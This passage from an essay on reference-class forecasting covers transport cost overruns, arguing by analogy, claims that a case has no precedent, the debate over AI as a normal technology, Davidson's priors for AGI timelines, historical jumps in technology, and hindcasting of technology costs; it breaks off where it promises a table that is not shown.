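Large public projects provide the longest record of forecasts made by people who wanted a particular answer. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* compares forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Railways cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Railways also carried about half the passengers that planners had expected, while road traffic was about 10% higher than forecast.

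Flyvbjerg considers three explanations for errors in cost forecasts: poor data and honest mistakes, optimism, and strategic misrepresentation to get a project approved. If the first were the only cause, he argues, the errors should fall on both sides of zero and shrink as methods improve. Instead, the forecasts were mostly too low and were no better after 70 years. He expects misrepresentation to matter more, and optimism less, as political pressure rises. But both make forecasts too low, so overruns alone can't distinguish them. Interviews in which planners describe pressure to produce attractive figures are better evidence of intent, although they don't show how common misrepresentation is.

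Critics reply that projects often change after approval. If a city adds two stations to a railway, part of the overrun is the price of a larger railway, and measuring from a later budget would give a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg measures from the forecast available at the decision to build because the decision rested on it. This is the right baseline for judging how well the decision makers were informed, but it doesn't show why the cost rose.

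Critics also point out that overruns can occur when every forecast is honest. Suppose a government compares five possible railways that would each cost $100 million. The estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the government builds the one with the lowest estimate. As with the shortest of five time estimates, the lowest will be about 1.16 standard deviations too low on average:

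100 − 1.16 × 20 ≈ $77 million

The railway then costs about 30% more than forecast, though nobody lied or was too hopeful. Governments rarely choose among five projects that differ only in their estimates, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

The traffic figures for roads are hard to explain by either deliberate exaggeration or selection of the most promising estimates. Both should make actual traffic fall short of the forecast, as it did on railways. The record does show that forecasts often err in the direction their sponsors would like. But planners usually build their forecasts from the details of a project, so the record provides little evidence about how people choose among reference classes.

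### Separating motive from judgement

The designs differ in how well they can separate a preference from an honest judgement.

| Evidence | Did the researchers assign the preference? | Could they see the rejected options? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer groups for executive pay | No | Yes, other companies' pay is public |
| Analysts' comparable firms | No | Yes, other valuations are public |
| Research teams on immigration | No | No, teams reported only their final models |
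| AI agents with opposing beliefs | Yes, as a statement of belief | Yes, the logs record every model |
| Transport forecasts | No | Usually not |

A direct test for technology forecasting would combine the strengths of these designs. Researchers could describe a new energy technology to participants and offer two reference classes, factory-made technologies and all energy technologies. Half the participants would see a base rate of 58% for the factory-made class and 30% for the other, and the rest would see the figures swapped. Each class would contain the same technologies for everyone, so its similarity to the new technology would stay the same. The researchers would also promise some randomly chosen participants a bonus if they persuaded an investor.

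Suppose 70% of the participants with a bonus chose the factory-made class when it had the higher rate and 40% chose it when it had the lower one, a difference of 30 percentage points. If swapping the rates also made a difference of 10 points among participants without a bonus, perhaps because a high rate seemed more plausible to them, the bonus would account for the other 20. The researchers could then ask for a private forecast and pay for accuracy to find out whether the participants had fooled themselves or only the investor.

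## Single analogies and claims that a case has no precedent

In public arguments about technology, people often cite only one past case, or claim that no past case is relevant. A reference class with one member provides almost no statistics and an empty class provides none, so people can reach the conclusion they prefer even more easily than when they choose between classes with many members.

### What one comparison can establish

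An analogy has fewer cases than a reference class, the cases are usually less similar to the new one, and whoever picked them usually knew how they had turned out. The small number of cases is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Laplace's rule gives a probability of success of 1/2 with no past cases, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure, so one case, even one drawn at random, moves the forecast by only about 17 percentage points.

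A single analogy can provide no evidence at all if the forecaster selects it to fit a conclusion. With 60 successes and 140 failures among the 200 hypothetical energy technologies, both an enthusiast and a sceptic can always find a case that suits them. A single case also can't show how much outcomes vary, so any difference between the old technology and the new one might be decisive. Some forecasters reduce these problems by collecting and rating several comparisons, a method called structured analogies.

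An analogy is more useful for showing that something is possible than for predicting when it will happen. Birds proved that objects heavier than air can fly. One example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, no matter how or why someone chose that example. But people had watched birds for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

An analogy can also suggest a mechanism. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but most gained little until decades later, when they rearranged their buildings and work around the motors. A forecaster who suspects that a new technology will follow the same path can test whether firms that reorganise gain more than firms that don't. If the data support this, the forecaster can cite them instead of relying on the analogy.

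### Changing minds without new facts

*Rhetoric and analogies*, by the economists Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), defines rhetoric as changing other people's minds without giving them new information. A speaker can do this with an analogy by pointing out similarities between cases, so that listeners reorganise what they already know and notice a regularity.

Suppose an investor is considering a new communication device. A friend says it resembles the telephone, because each owner benefits when more people have one. The investor already knew how telephones work and how widely they spread, but she now thinks the device is more likely to succeed. Her estimate might have fallen if the friend had instead mentioned the videophone AT&T launched in 1970, which had the same property but attracted few buyers.

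Aragones and colleagues give two formal models of analogy, show that they are equivalent, and prove that finding good analogies is computationally hard. Roughly, no known method is fast in every case, and the work can grow very rapidly with the size of the problem. Someone who describes past technologies by 50 features and wants the five that best explain which technologies succeeded has 2,118,760 sets to compare. With 100 features, there are about 75 million. These counts show why a person can't try every set, but they don't prove that the problem is hard, since there might be a shortcut.

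Recognising a good comparison can be much easier than finding one. The investor sees at once that the telephone is a good comparison, but may never think of the videophone. A speaker with the time and motive to search therefore has an advantage over the audience. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computation a person or machine needs to produce a persuasive message as a key part of what makes persuasion hard.

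People may also choose different analogies for good reasons. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) studied people who predict from similar past cases while learning from those same cases which attributes matter. With many observations and few relevant variables, one measure of similarity fits best. But when there are many variables relative to observations, several measures usually fit equally well, so rational people who have seen the same cases may hold different beliefs. New technologies have few predecessors and many features, so disagreement over analogies is not, by itself, a sign of bias.

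### Explanations fitted to the record

A speaker who wants to escape an unfavourable record can propose a new explanation of it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, analyse a persuader who can't change the data but sees it before deciding how to explain it. In their theory, the listener accepts whichever explanation makes the known data most likely.

The main example is an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict whether the sixth will succeed. If all the start-ups have the same chance of success, Laplace's rule estimates that chance as (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. The entrepreneur says the failures no longer count because things changed after the second one. Counting only the last three start-ups raises the estimate to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

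The investor compares how likely each explanation makes the exact record, giving equal weight to every possible success rate θ:

one rate throughout: ∫(1 − θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%

a new rate after the second failure: ∫(1 − θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 ≈ 8.3%

(All the integrals run from 0 to 1.) The investor believes the entrepreneur's story because it fits five times better, although the rate never changed in this example.

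She forgets that the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing the results. Suppose she had initially put the chance of a change at 10%, equally likely at each of the four points between start-ups. If she weighs all the possibilities by how plausible they were beforehand and how well they fit the results, her forecast is 61%. Even if she had initially put the chance of a change at 50%, her forecast would be 70%.

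A longer record doesn't necessarily protect her either. It contains more places where a persuader can say that things changed, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that false explanations do especially well when outcomes depend heavily on luck. But the persuader faces one limit, because if an explanation makes the data unsurprising, the data shouldn't change anyone's beliefs much. For instance, a persuader can't use one successful free throw to convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James, since ordinary players make free throws all the time.

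Competition between persuaders can also keep people from learning. Each side has to offer an explanation that fits the record at least as well as its rival's. Once every outcome looks unsurprising, listeners have little reason to change their initial beliefs. This could partly explain why long disputes over technological history change so few minds.

The theory assumes that listeners have no prior opinion about which explanations are likely and can't invent their own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare them to a comedian's audience, who can tell whether a joke is funny but would struggle to write one. They report that their main results still hold if listeners distrust biased persuaders or average over several explanations, though averaging makes the effect much smaller in the start-up example.

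### Whether analogies shape decisions

Someone might cite an analogy only to defend a decision they made for other reasons. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) examined whether American leaders did this when they decided to intervene in Vietnam in 1965. The leaders and their advisers had three main precedents in mind. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia. In Korea, American troops fought off a communist invasion, but China entered the war when the Americans advanced north. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated the French.

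Public speeches are poor evidence because leaders would cite history in them whether or not it had influenced their choice. Khong therefore relied on interviews with senior officials and on newly declassified documents, which record what officials told one another. He then examined whether the three analogies could account for the officials' choices. According to a reader's notes on *Analogies at War*, the lesson of Korea was to escalate gradually, the lesson of Munich was to avoid appeasement, and Dien Bien Phu was a warning that the other two overshadowed. The lesson of Korea is important because hostility to communism alone could explain why the United States intervened, but not why the government preferred a limited intervention to an all-out one.

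Khong concluded that leaders used analogies both to justify their policies and to think, for example when judging what was at stake and whether an option would work. He drew on cognitive psychology to explain why they often reasoned badly with analogies. According to the same reader's notes, they relied on surface similarities and kept believing in an analogy despite contrary evidence.

This is better evidence than speeches, but advisers also try to win arguments in private, and officials may remember their own reasoning as tidier than it was. It also doesn't show how each official came to favour one precedent over another. Someone who already wanted to intervene may have sincerely found Munich more convincing than Dien Bien Phu. That preference would then have influenced the choice of analogy, even if the analogy went on to shape the details of the decision.

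### Electricity, nuclear weapons or a new species

People compare artificial intelligence with many things, and three of the most common comparisons suggest very different futures.

| Comparison | Similarity | What people infer | What they may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Useful in almost every industry | Change takes decades, and existing institutions can adapt | Electricity can't do research or improve its own design |
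| Nuclear weapons | Great power for whoever has it first | Governments should race to build it, or agree to restrict it | Software is easy to copy and has many civilian uses |
| A new species | Pursues goals of its own | People may face a competitor they can't control | Companies design AI systems, sell them and can withdraw them |

The first two comparisons even suggest different timescales. Thomas Edison opened his first American power station in 1882, and electric motors took about forty years to transform factories. Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, less than seven years later. Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The electricity figure is more useful for forecasting when AI will affect most jobs, because it covers how long businesses took to reorganise. The fission figure covers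 how long one government took to build a device at almost any cost, so it is more useful for estimating how quickly a determined state could build a particular system.

The nuclear comparison can also support opposite policies. In a comment on *Outside View of Singularity*, a reader recalled that Albert Einstein had approached President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, and hoped someone equally famous could persuade the government to start a similar project for superhuman AI. The reader thought governments would take control of such a machine anyway. Others could use the same history to argue for a treaty. But inspectors enforcing nuclear treaties can look for uranium and the large plants that enrich it, while anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it like any other file.

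The lesson changes again when the comparison is with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a 2023 interview with Hanania, Robin Hanson said that people who expected a reactor accident to blow up half the world would be right to want no reactors. Hanania found it discouraging that fear of accidents had largely stopped the construction of nuclear plants.

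People who agree that AI resembles a new species can still disagree about which species to compare it to. Neanderthals died out after modern humans spread into Europe, whereas dogs and wheat flourished because people found them useful. Another reader of Hanson's 2008 post described AI as a new population with "computers for minds and databases for genomes". That description makes it easy to imagine AI systems competing with people for survival, but unlike AI systems, wild animals evolved to survive and reproduce without any company choosing their behaviour.

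Hanson prefers to compare AI with a company. He told Hanania that any ordinary corporation is already a kind of superintelligence, because it can do far more than any individual and can improve itself. Yet corporations improve slowly and don't take over the world. This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks self-improvement must lead to an explosion. But a company consists of people, who learn at a human pace and can refuse orders, and that may be why companies grow slowly and stay under control.

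### Claims that a case is unique

Someone who dislikes all these comparisons can make an exception claim, which says that a case differs so much from past cases that their base rates don't apply to it. Hanson's 2008 warning about such claims mostly concerned motive. In the 2023 interview he added an argument from the size of past innovations. The speed and energy efficiency of locomotives, for example, improved fairly steadily, with an occasional jump. Even his three growth transitions sped up growth across the whole world, not in one small part of it. A small AI project that suddenly outgrew everything else would be unlike anything in that record. Hanson put the chance of the catastrophe that Yudkowsky expects at less than 1%.

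The record is a good reason to start with a low probability, but it doesn't determine how low. If every innovation counts as a chance for such a takeover, there have been millions of chances and no takeovers, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of almost zero. If only the three great transitions count, the rule gives 1 in 5. Hanson's figure therefore depends partly on a judgement about which past events count as chances.

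He also pointed out that people have become excited about automation roughly every 30 years since at least the 1930s, each time because of a machine that did something new. He was misled himself in the 1980s, when news reports persuaded him to leave graduate school for a job in AI research. This history shows that excitement is a poor guide, but it is much weaker evidence about what the latest machines can do, because each boom concerned different machines.

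#### Uniqueness bias

Managers also claim that ordinary projects are exceptional. In 2014 Bent Flyvbjerg coined the term "uniqueness bias" for planners' tendency to see their projects as more singular than they are. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) attributes it partly to confusing what is new locally with what is new everywhere. A city's first underground railway is new to its planners, although many other cities have built one. If the planners think they have little to learn from those cities, they will probably underestimate the risks.

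In *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues analysed more than 1,300 IT projects at 34 companies, with budgets from $77,000 to $4.5 billion. They studied 219 of these closely to find out whether managers thought their projects were unique. They found no correlation between how unique a project was and how unique its managers believed it to be. However, the more unique managers believed a project to be, the more likely it was to exceed its budget, and the larger the overrun tended to be.

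The newsletter Confluity reports some of the figures secondhand. Teams rated their project's uniqueness from 1 to 10, and each extra point was associated with an average increase of five percentage points in cost overrun. About one in five teams gave a rating above 7, and their projects overspent by 45 percentage points more than the rest. At five percentage points per step, a gap that large would occur only between ratings of 1 and 10. If both figures are right, overruns must rise much more steeply near the top of the scale.

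A correlation doesn't show that believing a project is unique causes overruns. Unusual projects might overrun because they are harder, though the lack of a link between real and perceived uniqueness counts against this if the researchers measured real uniqueness well. A manager whose project is already in trouble may also call it unique as an excuse. To rule this out, researchers would need ratings from before the trouble began.

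Some claims that a case has no precedent are deliberate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that managers present projects as unique partly by choice, because new things attract support and funding. A founder has the same incentive to tell investors that her technology is unlike anything before it, which makes the product sound more exciting and can also help her avoid a low base rate.

But claims that a case is an exception are sometimes true. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared IT projects with 22 other types of project, starting from the hypothesis that their cost risk was no different. IT projects turned out to be riskier than any other type, mainly because of extreme overruns. The claim could be tested because there were records of many IT projects and many projects of other types. The result doesn't support a manager who thinks his own IT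 project will escape the usual problems. If anything, he should expect a larger overrun.

#### The opposite error

People can also force something new into an old class. In the same interview, Hanson imagined someone in 1500 who foresaw that the twentieth century would have powerful machines and wanted to help people manage them. That person might have studied the nearest thing they knew, a windmill, and worked out what to do if its owner misused it. The advice would have been little help with tanks or aircraft. Hanson thinks that people who try to make future AI safe by studying current systems have much the same problem.

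Contact with aliens is an even harder case. In the comments on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, one participant thought the obvious outside view was to look at previous examples of contact. Another asked why nobody extended the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advanced, which would predict very peaceful aliens. All the past encounters were between groups of humans, who share a biology and a planet. Even many such encounters don't help if aliens differ from humans in ways that affect the outcome.

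### The dispute over AI as a normal technology

A public argument about AI now centers on whether to use an old reference class or claim an exception. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI belongs with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still transform society, as both of those did. They reject the tendency of both utopian and dystopian forecasts to treat AI as a separate species that could become superintelligent. They offer their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

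Their argument depends on a mechanism as well as a comparison. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing new methods from building products and getting people to use them. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. People then start to use the product and eventually change how they work. He warns that tests of a model don't show whether products based on it are useful. On this view, a sudden improvement in AI models doesn't imply an equally sudden change in the economy.

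Suppose, for illustration, that earlier technologies took 10 years to get from invention to useful products and another 30 to spread. If AI made the first stage five times faster and didn't change the second, the total would fall from 40 years to 32. If it made both stages five times faster, the total would fall to 8. Someone can believe that AI research is accelerating dramatically and still expect slow change if they think adoption depends on things AI can't speed up, such as regulation, training and trust.

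AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that the old limits will last. The group, directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that calculations about what it can't do are irrelevant. The group calls this difference "paradigmatic". Its argument for treating AI as an exception is much stronger than simply saying that AI is special, because it identifies a feature that electricity lacked. But until self-improvement takes off, most of what we observe may be consistent with both forecasts.

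Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. If so, forecasters should allow for a wider range of outcomes, including slower or less dramatic ones than the comparison suggests. Greater uncertainty alone isn't a reason to expect faster change. *Understanding AI as a social technology* proposes a third way to see AI, outside these two camps.

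The phrase "normal technology" has also influenced the debate. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, praises it as a catchphrase fit for a bumper sticker and predicts that it will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". The word "normal" can mislead readers into expecting little change, when Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind a technology as important as electricity.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, returned to the subject and announced plans to expand the idea into a book. According to a summary on daily.dev, it explained that people with instant access to AI tools still need time to put them to good use. It also said that finding a middle ground with Kokotajlo's camp was hard because the two sides make different causal assumptions. It called the rise in interest in the earlier essay after GPT-5's release strange, and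 questioned how reliable people's views could be if a single product changed them.

The dispute has continued in 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to sharing the wish. Wanting a forecast to be true doesn't make it false, and other people have reasons to prefer the opposite answer. If AI seems unprecedented, AI companies may attract more investment, and researchers who study catastrophic risks may attract more attention. In May, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson 2026) presented whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

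*Grounded Scaling*, a technical paper published in June 2026, sets out what would settle part of the argument. It claims that AI agents will improve slowly until their software environments can reliably check their work, and that gains will then build on one another. It predicts a visible turning point in how often agents complete their tasks. If success rises smoothly instead, the paper promises to retract this claim and accept that the result favours Narayanan and Kapoor.

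The commitment is admirable, but the test covers only part of the disagreement. Steady improvement can still be very fast, as it long was for computing power, so a smooth curve in agents' test results wouldn't show that AI will spread slowly. Nor would a sharp upward turn show that it will spread quickly, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gap between what models can do and what organisations do with them.

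The two sides also disagree about the consequences of being wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* gives no probabilities, but argues that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls for urgent work on governance and on making AI systems act as intended. Neither argument makes it more or less likely that AI is an exception, because both are about which precautions to take, and people can reasonably take precautions against something they consider unlikely.

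### Evidence that would justify an exception

A claim that a new technology is an exception should at least identify how it differs from past cases and explain how that difference changes the outcome. But a plausible explanation alone adds little, because people can produce one for most technologies. Suppose that 5 out of 100 new technologies really break with the past, and that enthusiasts make a plausible exception claim for all 5 and for 45 of the other 95. Only 10% of the 50 technologies with such a claim are real exceptions. Now suppose that 80% of real exceptions and 10% of the others pass a test of the proposed mechanism. On average, 4 real exceptions and 4.5 false ones would pass, so passing raises the probability that a technology is a real exception from 10% to 47%.

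The best test compares past cases that have the supposedly important feature with past cases that don't, as the researchers did for IT projects. If no past case has the feature, forecasters can still measure the mechanism in the present case, as Fermi did by calculating when his reactor would start. In both situations, they should say what result they expect before they look. Otherwise they are free to fit the test to the results, like the entrepreneur who chose his turning point after seeing which start-ups had failed.

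A technology may also be exceptional in only one respect. For AI, it would be useful to measure whether AI systems speed up AI research, and whether the gain lasts when researchers still have to wait for experiments and new computers. It would also be useful to measure how long hospitals, banks or factories take to adopt an AI system for routine use once it can do a task reliably, and to compare that with earlier technologies. If research accelerated but adoption took as long as before, forecasters would have good reason to abandon the old base rates for invention and keep them for adoption. If adoption time also fell sharply in many industries, not just software, the comparison with electricity would lose most of its value for predicting timing.

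## Technology forecasts that state their reference classes

When forecasters state their reference classes and show their arithmetic, readers can substitute a different class and see how much the forecast changes. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) lets readers do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI. He wanted a starting estimate for someone who knew how long researchers had been trying to build AGI and how much effort they had put in, but had no idea how close they were.

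### Four classes for artificial general intelligence

The calculation starts from *p*, the chance that the first year of serious research would succeed. Davidson counts from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched AI as a field. Each year of failure makes AGI look harder, so after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is:

1/(1/*p* + *n*)

If *p* is 1/300, the chance falls to 1 in 364 after the 64 years without AGI up to the end of 2020. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *p* is 1/2. Davidson rejected it because someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years.

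To get the chance of success at some point in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, we multiply the chances of failure in each year and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

16/(1/*p* + 79)

When *p* is 1/1000, the forecast is 16/1079, or 1.5%. At 1/300 it is 4.2%, and at 1/100 it is 8.9%. These match Davidson's published figures. The forecast can't exceed 20% however large *p* is, because 64 years of failure are strong evidence against the expectation that AGI would be easy.

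Davidson used four reference classes to narrow down *p*. The third column below applies the formula to the values he drew from each class.

| Reference class | First-year chance *p* | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most |
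| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He considered the ambitious technologies most relevant, and for these he had a list of 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, which he tried to correct for in his cautious estimate. The range within this class is wider than the differences between classes. Two people who agree to compare AGI with other ambitious technologies could still defend forecasts as far apart as 0.5% and 12%.

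Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time from a technology's conception to its realisation. He didn't work out what forecasts these would imply, but two examples of the second class give rough figures. His model gives a 50% chance of success within about 1/*p* years. Computers took about a century to get from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, which suggests a *p* of 1/100 and a forecast of 8.9%. Flight took more than 2,000 years to get from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which suggests a *p* of at most 1/2000 and a forecast of less than 0.8%.

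His preferred range for *p* was 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. He called all four arguments fairly weak, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He said he picked the four classes because he could extract a somewhat meaningful number from them, not because they were the most relevant.

Davidson's existing opinion could still affect the result, because he sometimes adjusted the inputs based on his sense of a reasonable final forecast. This is a sensible check on a strange answer, but it also lets a forecaster keep the answer they started with. He chose 2036 because Open Philanthropy's chief executive had said in 2016 that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Davidson's final estimate was 8% for AGI, a somewhat different milestone, which gives no sign that he skewed his inputs to support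 his employer.

#### Which failures count

The formula's result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate was 4% when he counted calendar years and 8% when he counted percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers. It rose to 15% when he counted increases in the computing power used to develop AI, although this version also gave half its weight to a later starting date. Research effort and computing power were growing fast, so he expected many more attempts by 2036 when he counted their growth than when he counted years. His final 8% is a weighted average of these versions, with some allowance for AGI being impossible, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

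The starting date matters even more if we choose it carelessly. With *p* at 1/100, counting from 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, gives a 12% chance by 2036. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, and counting every year since as a failure gives 0.22%, more than fifty times lower. Davidson objected that technology progressed far more slowly in the ancient world than it does now. When he weighted the years by a measure of technological progress, the forecast rose to 5%.

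#### What the formula leaves out

AI has improved a great deal since Davidson's report. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI agents can also run their own statistical analyses, as they did in the experiments with assigned beliefs.

None of this enters the formula, which includes only whether AGI has arrived. If we count the years from 2021 to 2025 as five more failures, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9% when *p* is 1/300. Most of the fall comes from having fewer years left, but counting five years of rapid progress as failures also slightly lowers the estimated chance of AGI in each remaining year.

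Davidson knew that his method ignored this kind of evidence, and he thought this made its near-term forecasts too high because the best systems of 2020 were so far from AGI. He intended the result as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, so later progress doesn't refute it. But that progress does make the original 4% or 8% a poor forecast to quote today without adjustment.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

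People who expect AGI also disagree about whether it will arrive gradually or after a sudden leap. To find out how common such leaps are, researchers at AI Impacts collected historical records of things like ship sizes, bridge lengths and the strength of explosives. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a leap by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, so the invention came 95 years early.

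The researchers called a jump large if it represented at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. They examined 38 trends and found that ten events had caused large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
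- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at an unusually high temperature

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that 32% of the trends had at least one jump of this kind, and that the average rate was about 0.1% a year for each trend. The yearly rate is so much lower because some of the records cover thousands of years. At that rate, the chance of a jump in the next 20 years is about 2%. A forecaster can therefore make a leap in AI seem likely by quoting the 32%, or unlikely by quoting the yearly rate.

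#### How the sample affects the rate

Neither figure is a good base rate for technologies in general, because the researchers started with inventions that they or others thought might have caused a jump, and then searched for suitable measurements. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged that it had no formal procedure for selecting cases and that the sample probably contained far too many large jumps. For example, if the 38 trends were the most promising of 380 and the rest had no jumps, the true share would be 3.2% instead of 32%.

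The project therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound. Even this bound needs some care, because the researchers examined several trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The sample is more useful for showing that large jumps happen and for studying their circumstances than for estimating their frequency.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had shown a big jump. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would reduce the share to 8%.

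Sempere's sample is better, but his measurements are weaker. He relied mostly on a quick reading of each technology's Wikipedia article and his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps might make him see too many. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation pointed out that some of his categories, such as robotics, were very broad. A broad category contains many technologies, so it can easily include a jump even if jumps are rare.

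| Class | Share with a jump |
|---|---|
| All 38 AI Impacts trends, large and robust jumps | 32% |
| The two AI trends among them, jumps of at least ten years | 0% |
| Sempere's 50 technologies, big jumps | 24% |
| The same 50 technologies, his guess for large and robust jumps | 8% |

The AI trends seem the most similar to future AI, but there are only two, and one covers just three years of an image recognition contest. The other, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, was so smooth that Grace noticed a point that was only four years ahead of the trend.

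For AI, Sempere started from roughly 10%, an estimate he had taken from 50 technologies, and raised it to about 30%, partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump. He made this adjustment by intuition and admitted that he had no principled method for it. Other commenters disputed the basis for the increase, arguing that GPT-3 had continued an existing trend.

#### How the measurement creates the jump

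The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers expect a trend to follow. The Great Eastern was about 400 years early if they assumed that ship sizes grew linearly or exponentially. But the warships they compared it with had been getting bigger at an accelerating rate. If they extended that curve instead, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early, and the jumps they had found among the warships disappeared.

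At the earlier rate of progress, explosives would have taken about 7,000 more years to release as much energy for their weight as nuclear weapons did, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost of an explosion of a given size. Weight would matter to an analyst studying which weapons can fit in an aircraft, but not to one studying the cost of mining.

Some jumps happen because a technology has to meet a minimum requirement before it can compete for a record. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By 1919 they could, and they were already much faster than ships. Grace thinks someone watching missiles could have predicted a similar jump in the 1950s, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent. Transatlantic records account for four of the ten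 events, so adding or dropping this subject would noticeably change the results.

### Testing a forecasting method on past costs

A reference class can also consist of earlier forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies and forecast later costs as if from various dates in the past. This method, called hindcasting, gives thousands of results without waiting 20 years, although the forecasters already know which technologies are still around to study.

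Their method extends each technology's recent cost trend. If the cost has fallen by about 10% a year, they forecast that it will keep falling at that rate. Most of their tests used only the latest five yearly changes. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and compared each with the actual cost.

In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error for a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* yearly changes, grows in proportion to:

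τ + τ²/*m*

The τ term comes from unpredictable shocks that accumulate from year to year. The other term comes from mistakes in estimating the trend, which matter more at long range and less when the record is longer. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the two terms add up to 100 with a record of five yearly changes and 45 with a record of sixteen. The typical error is the square root of that sum, so the longer record reduces it by about a third.

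The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this version of the model predicted. Farmer and Lafond got a good match after they allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next. A forecaster who trusted the simpler version would have been overconfident, and could have discovered this only by testing many technologies together, because most individual records were too short.

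They then applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Their model gives a central forecast of about $0.15 in 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to almost $1.20. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The central forecast came from solar's own history, and they used the other technologies mainly to estimate how uncertain it was. Changing the reference class would therefore affect the width of the range more than its centre.

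#### Technologies outside the test

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study improving technologies, so they dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using the whole record, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have seen. The forecast errors they measured therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve. Randomly removing half of the remaining 53 barely changed the results, but this doesn't show how restoring the 13 would change them.

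This matters little for solar panels, whose costs had already been falling for decades. It matters much more for a new technology with no record of its own, because its forecast has to come from the history of something else. Suppose a company plans to make small nuclear reactors in a factory, and its first one produces electricity at $100 a unit. The table shows the cost after ten years if that cost follows the average trend Farmer and Lafond found for other energy technologies. They did not make this comparison themselves.

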